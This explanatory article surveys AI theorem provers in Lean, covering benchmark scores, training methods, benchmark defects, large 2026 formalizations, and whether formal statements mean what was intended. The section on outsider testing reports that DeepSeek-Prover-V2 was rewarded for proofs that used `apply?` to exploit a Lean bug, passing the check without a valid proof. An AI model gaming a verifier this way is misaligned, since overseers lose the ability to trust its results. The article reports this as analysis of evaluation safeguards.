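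Pass@k is also harder to apply to newer systems. A participant on the Lean community's discussion board pointed out in January 2026 that a model able to call Lean at any time may test and revise a proof many times before submitting it, so the number of attempts is no longer well defined.

### Splitting theorems into subgoals

A hard theorem may be easier to prove in pieces. To make training examples for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Ren and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, to plan a proof in prose and then write an outline in Lean. For the earlier example, that n³ − n is always divisible by 6, an outline could look like this:

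```
theorem div_six (n : ℤ) : 6 ∣ n^3 - n := by
  have h2 : 2 ∣ n^3 - n := by sorry
  have h3 : 3 ∣ n^3 - n := by sorry
  omega
```

Each `have` line states a subgoal, with `sorry` in place of its proof. The last line calls a tactic for whole-number arithmetic, which derives divisibility by 6 from the two subgoals. A small prover model then tries to replace each `sorry` with a proof. If it replaces them all, the result is a complete proof of a theorem that the small model couldn't prove as a whole. The team paired several hundred such proofs with DeepSeek-V3's prose reasoning and used the pairs to teach the new model to reason before writing Lean. The subgoals also became training problems.

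During reinforcement learning, the model's proofs often didn't follow its own plan, so Ren and colleagues added a penalty early in this training for leaving out planned subgoals. They found that this improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps.

The paper does not test the model without the subgoal data, but it does compare the model's performance with and without written reasoning. At 32 attempts per problem on miniF2F, the largest model solved 82.4% with reasoning and 73.8% without. Reasoning makes each attempt about nine times as long, but the extra text alone does not seem to explain the gain. Without reasoning, the model reached only 76.7% even with 1,024 attempts, which add up to more than three times as much text as 32 attempts with reasoning. This is good evidence for reasoning before writing the proof, though not for using subgoals in particular.

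Kimina-Prover also reasons before it answers, mixing prose with snippets of Lean (*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, 2025). Its developers made the training examples by working backwards from finished formal proofs and matching informal ones, using a general model to fill in the reasoning that could have led from one to the other.

### Graded problems and repair

Lin and colleagues trained Goedel-Prover-V2 on problems generated to be at the right level of difficulty for it. When the model failed to prove a theorem, they extracted the unproved goals from its attempt and used them as new, easier problems. Some of these goals were false, so they added the negations too. They also had a general model write simpler versions of unsolved problems and harder versions of solved ones. Problems graded this way suit GRPO, but the paper's main experiments don't measure how much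 they contributed.

They did test the model's other new ability, repairing failed proofs. If Lean rejects an attempt, the model gets the error messages and writes a corrected version, up to twice. With 32 attempts, repair raised the larger model's score on miniF2F from 88.1% to 90.4%. Without repair, the model needed 128 attempts and a total text limit three times as high to do as well. On PutnamBench, repair raised the number of problems solved from 43 to 57.

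Part of the gain came from the error messages rather than from simply letting the model try again. When Lin and colleagues told the model that its proof had failed but withheld the messages, performance dropped significantly. Removing the model's earlier reasoning had a smaller effect. With the messages and up to five repairs, the model reached 92.7% on miniF2F in 32 attempts, slightly more than it achieved in 8,192 attempts without repair.

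Lin and colleagues also noticed that later training raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. For example, a model with a 10% chance of solving each of two problems per attempt has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@32 of about 97%. If training raises its chance on the first problem to 60% and lowers its chance on the second to zero, pass@1 triples to 30%, but pass@32 falls to 50% because the model no longer generates the approach that solved the second problem. To counter this loss of variety, they averaged the trained model's weights with those of the model it started from, which raised pass@32 again when the mix was right.

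The smaller Goedel-Prover-V2 model, with 8 billion parameters, solved 84.6% of miniF2F problems with up to 32 attempts per problem, while the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 82.4%. But its first training proofs came from the DeepSeek models, so the result doesn't show that a small team could have matched DeepSeek's work from scratch.

### Open models in 2026

Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) combines most of these ideas and is the strongest open prover in the sources for that year. It has 560 billion parameters, of which about 27 billion are active at a time. Three specialized models produced its training data, one to translate problems into Lean, one to write outlines and one to prove theorems. For each problem, the developers first tried generating whole proofs, then repairing them using Lean's messages, and finally writing an outline with separate lemmas. The finished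 model solved 97.1% of miniF2F with 72 attempts per problem and 41.5% of PutnamBench with at most 220.

Other developers worked on smaller provers. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters solved 86.1% of miniF2F with 32 attempts, beating a DeepSeek model about 167 times its size. Its developers started with about 800,000 examples that Lean had verified and made the collection two and a half times as large by adding altered versions of the statements. To save computation, they gave the altered versions only quick checks instead of running Lean on each one.

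The table gives scores for the best-known open models, with the number of attempts in brackets. PutnamBench has grown, so its counts refer to slightly different sets of problems.

| Model | Parameters | miniF2F | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover, February 2025 | 7 billion | 57.6% (32); 64.7% (25,600) | 7 solved (512) |
| Kimina-Prover Preview, April 2025 | 72 billion | 68.9% (32); 80.7% (8,192) | – |
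| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, April 2025 | 671 billion | 82.4% (32); 88.9% (8,192) | 22 solved (32); 49 solved (1,024) |
| Kimina-Prover, July 2025 | 72 billion | 84.0% (32); 87.7% (1,024) | – |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 with repair, August 2025 | 32 billion | 90.4% (32); 92.6% (1,024) | 57 solved (32); 86 solved (184) |
| LongCat-Flash-Prover, March 2026 | 560 billion | 97.1% (72) | 41.5% (up to 220) |
| Pythagoras-Prover, June 2026 | 4 billion | 86.1% (32) | – |

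Lin and colleagues list 47 problems solved by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, while Ren and colleagues report 49. Kimina-Prover later reached 92.2% on miniF2F by continuing to train during the test, as AlphaProof did. According to Jiang and colleagues, this took up to about 42,000 attempts.

### Where the benchmarks stand

Progress on miniF2F was slow at first. Jiang and colleagues list scores of 29.2% in 2021, 41.0% in 2022 and 68.4% at the end of 2024. Then, in July 2025, ByteDance's closed system Seed-Prover solved 243 of the 244 test problems.

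PutnamBench took a little longer to solve. *PutnamBench* (2024) reported that no method it tested could solve more than 1% of the problems. The record was 462 of 660 in December 2025, when Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025) reported solving 637 of the 672 problems then in the benchmark. Aleph, a closed system, had solved 668 by January 6, 2026, and all of them by August 25. Logical Intelligence says that each problem took about six hours and cost $74 on average, and that the most expensive one cost $1,469.

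*Numina Fuse* (2026) notes that five systems had reported perfect scores by September 2026. One of them, from NEAR AI, runs on DeepSeek V4, a general model rather than a specialized prover. Jiang and colleagues describe a similar approach in Numina-Lean-Agent, in which a general coding agent uses Lean and a search tool without special training in proving theorems. These systems still benefit from Lean's error messages, but a high score no longer requires training a separate prover model.

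Neither benchmark can now distinguish the best systems from one another, and newer ones use harder mathematics. The Lean website hosts a leaderboard for difficult problems, most of which have known informal solutions. Its organizers hoped that public models would be unable to solve most of the problems when it launched. ProofBench, which Epoch AI tracks, has 100 private problems at advanced-undergraduate or graduate level.

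### Errors in the problems

A score also depends on whether the benchmark's formal statements are correct. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, examined 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, including miniF2F but not PutnamBench. Their programs found 398 defects that Lean could confirm, such as statements with counterexamples and theorems with conditions that nothing can satisfy. The total is not an error rate, because half of the defects were unwarranted axioms in DeepSeek's ProverBench and some problems appear in several versions.

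Some errors make a problem impossible to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements and tested two open models on both versions. Neither model solved any of the originals. After the corrections, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model solved three and an 8-billion-parameter Kimina model solved two. Other errors make a problem too easy, for example by leaving out half of what the original asks. Provers scored lower when the researchers tested them on a corrected version of ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics. The two kinds of error can partly offset each other in the overall score, so a plausible score doesn't show that the individual problems are sound.

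The version of miniF2F matters too. They found 13 confirmed defects among the 488 problems in one early Lean 4 translation, and one in the version distributed with Kimina-Prover, which covers only the test half. Papers often don't specify which version they used. Lin and colleagues used Kimina's version, and Ren and colleagues used it with further corrections, which makes their scores easier to compare.

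Users of PutnamBench began finding suspicious statements soon after its release in July 2024. On the Lean community's discussion board, David Renshaw noticed that an example in the benchmark's paper used Lean's notation for default values in a way that probably changed its meaning, and Adam Topaz found another suspicious statement. The perfect scores of 2026 offer some reassurance, because a false statement has no valid proof, but some statements could still be easier than the original problems.

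### What outsiders can test

Outsiders can check a closed system's proofs if its developers publish them. With open weights, they can also run the model on corrected or altered problems, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues did, and study its failures. The history of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 shows why such testing is useful.

Ren and colleagues were surprised to find that their small model, writing proofs without prose reasoning, solved 13 PutnamBench problems that their large model could not. The small model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that converts the size of a set into a natural number, and they presented this as a skill it had discovered through reinforcement learning.

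Lean users examining DeepSeek's proofs found some that were wrong. These contained `apply?`, a command for people still working on a proof that searches the library for theorems that might help. Leaving it in has the same effect as `sorry`. Lean normally gives a warning, but a bug in the version DeepSeek used could suppress it. Lean then reported no error, even though it had never added the theorem to its list of proved results. Rute pointed out that `Cardinal.toNat` could trigger the bug. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that this may be why the small model beat the large one on some of these problems.

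Training rewarded the model for any script that passed the check, including some invalid ones. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three affected proofs, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench. Rute expected the miniF2F score to change by only one problem, so the bug barely affects DeepSeek's main result there, but it undermines the claim that the model discovered a new skill. According to a bug report based on three of the faulty solutions, DeepSeek would have caught the problem by checking that the theorem existed after Lean had processed the proof. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

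More than a year later, other researchers could still reproduce the behaviour because they had the weights. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes an experiment with the small DeepSeek model in the old version of Lean. In one attempt at a 1997 Putnam problem, the model wrote a series of tactics to try in order, with `apply?` as the last resort. A text search for `sorry` missed the gap because the word wasn't in the script, but the proof's list of axioms included `sorryAx`. When the researchers deleted the `apply?` line, Lean rejected the proof.

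Developers of later models added safeguards to the training itself. LongCat-Flash-Prover's training includes a program that compares the theorem in the finished proof with the one the model was given, and looks for axioms the model has added. Without such checks, a model can be rewarded for proving an altered theorem or assuming what it was supposed to prove.

Open weights also let people build on a prover without paying to train one. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) uses Goedel-Prover-V2 to try to prove a theorem directly. If these attempts fail, the system splits the theorem into smaller ones, looks up relevant results in the library and gives the smaller theorems to the same model.

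## Systems that prove research theorems in Lean

A prover can often write the proof of a contest problem in one attempt. Research theorems usually need many intermediate results, and sometimes whole areas of mathematics that Mathlib does not yet cover, so their formal proofs can run to thousands or even millions of lines. Systems write such long proofs by treating each one as a collection of lemmas (smaller theorems that lead to the main one) and keeping every lemma that Lean accepts.

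### Storing lemmas and revising the plan

In most of these systems, a language model plans the proof in prose, splits it into lemmas and states each lemma in Lean. The system then tries to prove the lemmas, stores those it proves, revises the plan wherever it can't prove a lemma, and repeats the cycle.

Suppose the task is to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 24 for every odd n. The model might propose two lemmas, that n³ − n is divisible by 3 and that it is divisible by 16 when n is odd. The prover proves the first but refutes the second, since n = 3 gives 24. A system that stores lemmas keeps the first and only has to replace the second, whereas a model that writes whole proofs would have to start again. The replacement can be divisibility by 8, which holds because n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), and n − 1 and n + 1 are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is a multiple of 4. Since 3 and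 8 share no factor, the two lemmas together prove divisibility by 24.

ByteDance's Seed-Prover, the closed system that nearly completed miniF2F in July 2025, relies on such a store. It writes whole proofs, but it states its lemmas as separate theorems before the main one, so later attempts can use any lemma Lean has accepted. After a failed attempt, the model gets Lean's error messages, the lemmas proved so far and a summary of what it has already tried. For the hardest problems, the system first generates thousands of conjectures about the problem, without a plan for using them. It tries to prove or refute each one and gives the model the most promising results.

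Aristotle, made by the company Harmonic, combines a model that reasons in prose with a separate prover. The reasoning model drafts an informal proof, splits it into lemmas and translates their statements into Lean. The prover then uses a tree search like AlphaProof's to look for formal proofs. The reasoning model revises its argument based on which lemmas the prover could prove.

Aristotle and Seed-Prover each produced formal proofs for five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, counting the geometry problem, which each gave to a separate geometry engine. Aristotle's five complete solutions were worth 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold that year. Seed-Prover had four complete proofs and part of a fifth when its official evaluation ended, enough for silver, and finished the fifth afterwards. Neither solved Problem 6, a combinatorics problem that asks how few rectangular tiles can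 cover a grid in a certain way. Combinatorics was still the weakest area, as it had been for AlphaProof.

Five months later, the best systems scored nearly the same on contest problems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam contest. AxiomProver, from the startup Axiom Math, and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12.

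### General models working as agents

Like Numina-Lean-Agent, many research projects of 2026 relied on general coding agents, which are language models that work through a long task by calling tools. *OpenProver* (2026) describes an agent with three Lean tools, which check code, search Mathlib by meaning, and save code so that later checks can build on it. The agent first looks for a proof in prose and then formalizes it. If Lean's errors expose a flaw in the argument, the agent repairs the prose. Its developers report that formalizing a proof is often harder than finding it, and they expect the gap to shrink as libraries grow.

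Research also requires new definitions, and Lean will accept a definition that doesn't mean what its author intended. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes how one system, Theo, tests a proposed definition by proving simple lemmas about it before building on it.

General models were also used for large formalization projects. One mathematician spent ten days guiding a general coding agent through the formalization of a theorem from plasma physics, and Aristotle, a specialized prover, proved more than a hundred of the lemmas. The project took 229 prompts, produced 10,445 lines of Lean and cost about $6,300. In another project, 30,000 Claude agents working on a shared code base formalized a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages within a week. They wrote 130,000 lines, at a cost no higher than the estimated salaries of a team of human experts.

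A specialized prover working alone could struggle with formalizations of this length. *LeanMarathon* (2026) presents a system that organizes agents for long formalizations. Its developers tested the system on two research papers about Erdős problems, and it formalized all seven target theorems in about 27,000 lines. Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours. The developers ran this comparison themselves, and Aristotle was the only commercial Lean agent they could access.

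### The main results of 2026

When an AI company announces a theorem proved in Lean, its system may have done one of three things:

- formalized a proof that people already had,
- formalized a proof that an AI system had first written in prose, or
- found a new proof by working in Lean from the start.

Formalizing a known proof makes the theorem more certain but doesn't usually produce a new theorem. The system also has a human argument to follow, which is a great advantage. The table lists the main results in order of announcement, and a dash means there is no reliable figure.

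| Month | Result | Kind of work | Lean code | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 9 Erdős problems and 44 other conjectures (Google DeepMind) | New proofs found in Lean | – | A few hundred dollars per problem |
| September | Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | Known proof formalized | 13 million lines | About 6 billion output tokens |
| September | Navier–Stokes blowup (OpenAI) | New AI proof, fully formalized | – | – |
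| October | 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | New AI proofs in prose, some formalized | With 290 theorems | – |
| October | Classification of finite simple groups (Axiom) | Known proof formalized and repaired | 43.1 million lines | – |
| November | VP ≠ VNP (Anthropic, OpenAI) | New AI proofs with Lean versions | – | – |

The two ways of producing a new proof overlap in practice. Anthropic reports that Claude has often formalized new results while still working on them. Claude seems to use the partial formal proofs to test its ideas, much as it uses numerical simulations.

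### New proofs found in Lean

AlphaProof Nexus, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2026, starts from an open problem that someone has already stated in Lean. Its simpler version is a language model that writes proofs and gets feedback from Lean. The full version coordinates several agents with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a pool of attempts and develops the better ones. These agents can call AlphaProof to prove small, well-defined goals.

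The full version solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it attempted, including two questions from 1970. It also proved 44 of 492 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) and answered a 15-year-old question in algebraic geometry.

The system worked on its own for hours or days at a time, but people did the work before and after. Gergely Bérczi, a mathematician at Aarhus University and a co-author of the paper, was the first research mathematician to use the system. According to the university, he identified suitable problems, validated the solutions and helped write prose versions of the proofs.

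Axiom divides the work similarly. Researchers give AxiomProver a problem in ordinary language, and it translates the problem into Lean and develops a proof. People then write the paper. By late May, five journals had accepted such papers, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive integers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Since 2024, Buzzard has been leading a project to formalize a proof. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents formalized a complete proof in 11 days.

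The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument. If Fermat's equation had a solution, one could use it to construct an elliptic curve with unusual properties, called the Frey curve. Wiles's methods show that this curve is modular, meaning that it corresponds to a highly symmetric function called a modular form. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then implies that a modular form of a particularly simple type must exist, but none does, so the equation has no solution.

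The first attempts at formalizing this failed. *Prove2Me* (2026), by the Columbia University group DAPLab, reports that the agents lost track of which theorems depended on which and duplicated one another's work. The successful run used DAPLab's platform, also called Prove2Me, where every theorem is a card in a graph, linked to the cards its proof relies on. An agent can take any open card and prove it assuming the linked statements are true. Other agents can work on those statements at the same time, and Lean doesn't have to process their proofs again whenever someone cites them.

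Under this arrangement, agents can waste a lot of work on a false statement, so other agents usually checked a statement before any agent tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* follows the run day by day and gives several examples. On the ninth day, the agents discovered at 10:10 a.m. that a statement was false, corrected it, and had proved everything in that branch by 12:54 p.m. On the last day, a false lemma passed one review because the reviewing agent had argued a case without computing it. Another agent did the computation and found a counterexample.

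The agents also overestimated how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the proof of a theorem by Barry Mazur. They finished it at about 9:40 that evening.

People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem but no other Lean and no mathematics. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher whose group designed Prove2Me, occasionally set priorities, for example "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". The agents produced the complete formal proof largely on their own, but they relied on a great deal of human work, including decades of published mathematics, Mathlib, and 106 files adapted from Buzzard's project and another formalization.

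The finished proof has 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas, and is more than five times the size of Mathlib. Because Prove2Me had checked each card separately, the team recompiled everything outside the platform before announcing the result.

The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates the cost at $300,000 by pricing the six billion output tokens at the public rate for a comparable model. The figure is only illustrative, because Anthropic pays less than the list price to run its own model, and the estimate leaves out the text that the agents read, which customers also pay for. The article compares the figure with the £1 million grant for Buzzard's project, which has a different aim. That project is meant to reduce the theorem by 2029 to results known by the late 1980s, in general, readable code that others can reuse.

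Smaller formalization projects no longer need a company's resources. In another experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions over three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification theorem lists them all. The list consists of several infinite families and 26 exceptional groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

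Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company formalized the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. People were more involved than in the Fermat run, with engineers and mathematicians directing dozens of agents throughout. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors. One of the four core contributors is Bhavik Mehta, who had proved Gordan's lemma for the Liquid Tensor Experiment. The agents started from a blueprint of the whole proof, split into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

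The published proof did not work exactly as written. Most of the problems were small, such as misprints or missing conditions, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof had to depart from the literature. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the results the classification needs. Huxiu reports that a claim in a 1986 proof of the theorem was false, with a counterexample among the known simple groups. Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two specialists in the subject, and closed the gap by proving a new theorem based on Solomon's work from 1976.

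### New AI proofs with Lean versions

LeanMarathon formalized a proof that an AI system had first written in prose. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked in 1980 whether a certain infinite sum must be irrational if the numbers in it grow fast enough. Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved the main case, and the result appeared in a research paper, which LeanMarathon then turned into 8,513 lines of Lean.

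The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it does not, because a solution can "blow up", or become infinite, in a finite time. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI had fully formalized its results in Lean.

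Human mathematicians had already found a promising approach. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster had posted related results, obtained with Levent Alpöge, in a programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. A dispute over credit followed. Buckmaster had Lean proofs of three results and held back a fourth because its verification was unfinished. Computational Complexity observes that Lean now serves as a time-stamp, which lets people claim a theorem before they have written an explanation. That gives them a reason to finish the code quickly and tidy it later.

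OpenAI's next release, on October 6, consisted of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) calls the day the "MathApocalypse". There are more manuscripts than problems. Retraction Watch (October 2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, gives 372 problems with a solution or some progress. Other accounts give 377, perhaps because they count problems with several parts differently.

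The figures for Lean code are harder to reconcile. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard writes that around 45% of the papers came with some code, which would be about 325. He also mentions 290 theorems with code, which would be 40% if each had its own paper. A third published figure, 162, probably counts problems, since it is 44% of the 372 problems. On any of these counts, more than half of the release had no Lean code.

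A paper can have some code without a formal proof of its main result. For about 38 of the 290 theorems, the code lacks even a statement of the paper's main theorem, which leaves about 250 that might have a formal proof of it. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published the collection before some of the formalizations were complete.

Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on November 23. The theorem concerns the determinant and the permanent, which have almost the same formula. For a table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger square tables, both combine a huge number of products, more than two quintillion for a table with 20 rows. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that needs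 only about n³ operations for a table with n rows.

Mathematicians had suspected since the late 1970s that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The new proofs confirm that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications, such as n³ or n¹⁰⁰, is enough to compute it. VP is roughly the class of formulas that can be computed this efficiently, and the theorem shows that it differs from VNP, a seemingly larger class that contains the permanent. Both companies supplied Lean versions of their proofs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released three days earlier, was itself written in Lean.

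### Why the code is so long

Much of the length comes from mathematics that Mathlib lacks. Before the agents could formalize Wiles's argument, they had to build the theory of modular curves and many other objects that his paper assumes. The code is also longer than it needs to be, and Anthropic's account of the Fermat proof gives unusually detailed figures.

The agents proved each card separately, so they often proved the same small facts again. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Around a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of code found elsewhere. Another 2.5 million lines are automatically generated, partly to keep each file's settings fixed so that its proof continues to work. Copied and generated lines make up at most about 40% of the total, so removing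 them would still leave a proof about three times the size of Mathlib.

The Claude agents also had little reason to look for good definitions, because they only had to get the next card accepted. Mathlib contributors, by contrast, try to find definitions that will suit many later theorems, since other people will use them and reviewers will object to bad ones. The agents defined modularity for a particular equation of a curve, and proved the theorems of Mazur and Ribet in versions just strong enough for Fermat's Last Theorem. The project's documentation warns against citing these versions as formalizations of the general theorems.

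The agents often chose a route based on what was already on the platform. On the ninth day, an agent thought of what it called "a beautiful route" to one lemma. The argument needed a way of counting zeros that no one had formalized, so the agent returned to its original plan. In Mazur's part of the proof, the agents followed an argument from his 1977 paper, though Claude believes that people usually cite a later one. An agent identified which argument they had followed by reading back through the finished proof after a human reviewer's remark.

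The code is difficult to reuse. When Buzzard tried to compile it, his computer quickly ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Updating the proof to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repairs. More than 900 files exceed Mathlib's length limit. Claude, in its own assessment, suggests using the code as a reference for new, human-led work instead of copying it into Mathlib.

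Buzzard is more hopeful about reuse. He told Anthropic that the proof has many layers, each built on earlier ones, and that machine-written formalizations are therefore "now robust enough to be built upon". Other projects aim for reusable code from the start. Tau Ceti is a library written entirely by AI systems, with people directing and reviewing the plans. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a 16-million-line version of a standard reference work on algebraic geometry, whose formal statements link to the original text.

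Code designed for reuse can still be long. The Stacks Project has about 7,500 pages, so Axiom's library uses some 2,100 lines of Lean per page, compared with 2,900 for its classification of finite simple groups and only about 260 for the combinatorics textbook. Pages in different subjects are hard to compare, and some need much more background than others, but the figures suggest that the subject can affect length more than plans to reuse the code do.

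### Success rates and missing failures

The best-documented success rates on open problems are low. AlphaProof Nexus solved 2.5% of the Erdős problems and 9% of the OEIS conjectures it tried. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that for OpenAI's October release, the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. If 372 of them led to a solution or some progress, the rate is also about 9%, but the rate for complete solutions must be lower. These problems differ greatly in difficulty and in how much attention they had received, so the percentages don't show which system is better.

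AlphaProof Nexus used a few hundred dollars of computing per problem, but it made 39 attempts for each Erdős problem it solved. If failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, each solution cost about ten thousand dollars, which may still be cheap for an answer to a 56-year-old question.

There is no success rate to report for the most famous results. A company that announces a proof of one major conjecture doesn't have to disclose how many others its system attempted. AxiomProver's accepted papers show that it can produce publishable results, but not how often it does. Jiang and colleagues want developers to publish each proof with the computing used, the human interventions and the project's history. They also warn against placing a benchmark score, a finished formalization and a solved open problem on one scale.

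*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 68 open conjectures as Lean statements, each of which a model must prove or disprove. Three of them concern the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that points at distance 1 always differ in colour, with one conjecture for each value still considered possible. Because the list is fixed, anyone can see which conjectures remain unsolved, even if a company announces only its successes.

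## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A list of conjectures stated in Lean is useful only if each statement expresses the conjecture it stands for. Lean's kernel can't check this because it receives only the code, so someone has to read each statement to check it, even if nobody reads the proof.

### A missing condition

In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard published a guide on his blog, Xena, to what "checked in Lean" means when an AI system wrote the code. His first example looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. In slightly different notation, it is:

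```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers n, a, b and c, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides are 0, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles the definition, because a definition can express a false statement.

To repair it, the author has to require a, b and c to be positive. The theorem that Anthropic's agents proved includes this condition, as Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, shows. In the notation above, it becomes:

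```
∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The condition on c is there only for symmetry, because c can't be 0 if a and b are positive.

Anyone trying to prove the faulty version would eventually have noticed the mistake, since a false statement has no proof. A mistake that leaves the statement true is more dangerous. Suppose the formal statement had also required n to be a multiple of 4. Fermat's argument for fourth powers covers that case, so Lean would accept a short proof under the name of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took more than 350 years to prove.

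The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* warn about formal statements whose conditions nothing satisfies. Their example is the claim that every prime greater than 2 is odd. If someone types "less than" instead of "greater than", the statement is about primes below 2. There are none, so Lean will accept a proof that they are all odd, and also a proof that they are all even.

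Default values can hide a mistake too. Functions in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib's authors chose values for cases that mathematicians would call undefined. For example, 1/0 is 0, and so is the least element of an empty set of natural numbers. If someone defines a number as the smallest natural number that solves an equation, and the equation has no such solution, Lean will use 0 without a warning.

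A familiar name in a Lean file doesn't guarantee the usual meaning. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that anyone can write a complicated statement and call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. A user can even redefine the natural numbers or their operations, so a line that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem means something else.

### Statements that rest on thousands of lines

A Lean user can check the Fermat statement in a minute because it needs only whole numbers, powers and inequalities. Some theorems are about objects that Mathlib does not yet define, so the reader also has to check the new definitions.

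The Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, is about which topological features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same sort inside it. Buzzard describes a formal statement of it that a contributor has proposed for Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures. The statement alone needs more than 10,000 lines of code in addition to Mathlib, partly because Mathlib has no cycle class map, which links the smaller shapes to the topological features.

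The classification of finite simple groups has a formal proof. The theorem's statement is only five lines long, but the file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of these are crucial, because they hold the definitions that give the theorem its meaning, including those of the 26 exceptional groups. He has not met anyone who claims to have checked these definitions carefully. AI systems both write and review the code in Tau Ceti.

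Lean users had hoped to write this statement themselves. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) presented a version in Lean without the proofs. It defined some of the exceptional groups by presentations, which are lists of generators and the equations they satisfy. In a November 2024 post on the community's discussion board, Johan Commelin suggested updating it for the current version of Lean. He thought that AI systems might write the proofs but that people should still write the statement.

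### Code for a different theorem

The formal statement can also be correct but different from the one in the paper, as it is for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code. Buzzard's example is paper 194, which presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960. The conjecture says that a ring's multiplicity, one measure of how complicated the ring is, can't decrease when one extends the ring in a well-behaved way. The paper covers every case, but the main theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement in itself.

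OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the full conjecture, but readers who see a paper with Lean code may wrongly assume that the code verifies everything in the paper. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the release's paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a conjecture that connects topology with higher category theory, could mislead readers in the same way.

A mismatch can also arise before anyone writes Lean. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official wording of the Navier–Stokes problem offers several options, one of which allows an external force to act on the fluid. OpenAI's solution uses a force designed to make the flow blow up. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had been thinking of the problem without a force. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, considers the Clay problem settled and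 the main problem still open. Three other mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method can't work without such a contrived force. Comparing the Lean statement with the official wording would not have revealed this disagreement, because it is about the wording itself.

### Whether the code vouches for the prose

Many AI proofs come as a paper in ordinary prose together with Lean code. If the formal statement is right and the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem holds. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026), Alexander Bastounis, Francesca Circelli and Anders Hansen argue that the paper's argument can still be wrong, starting with a school-level example.

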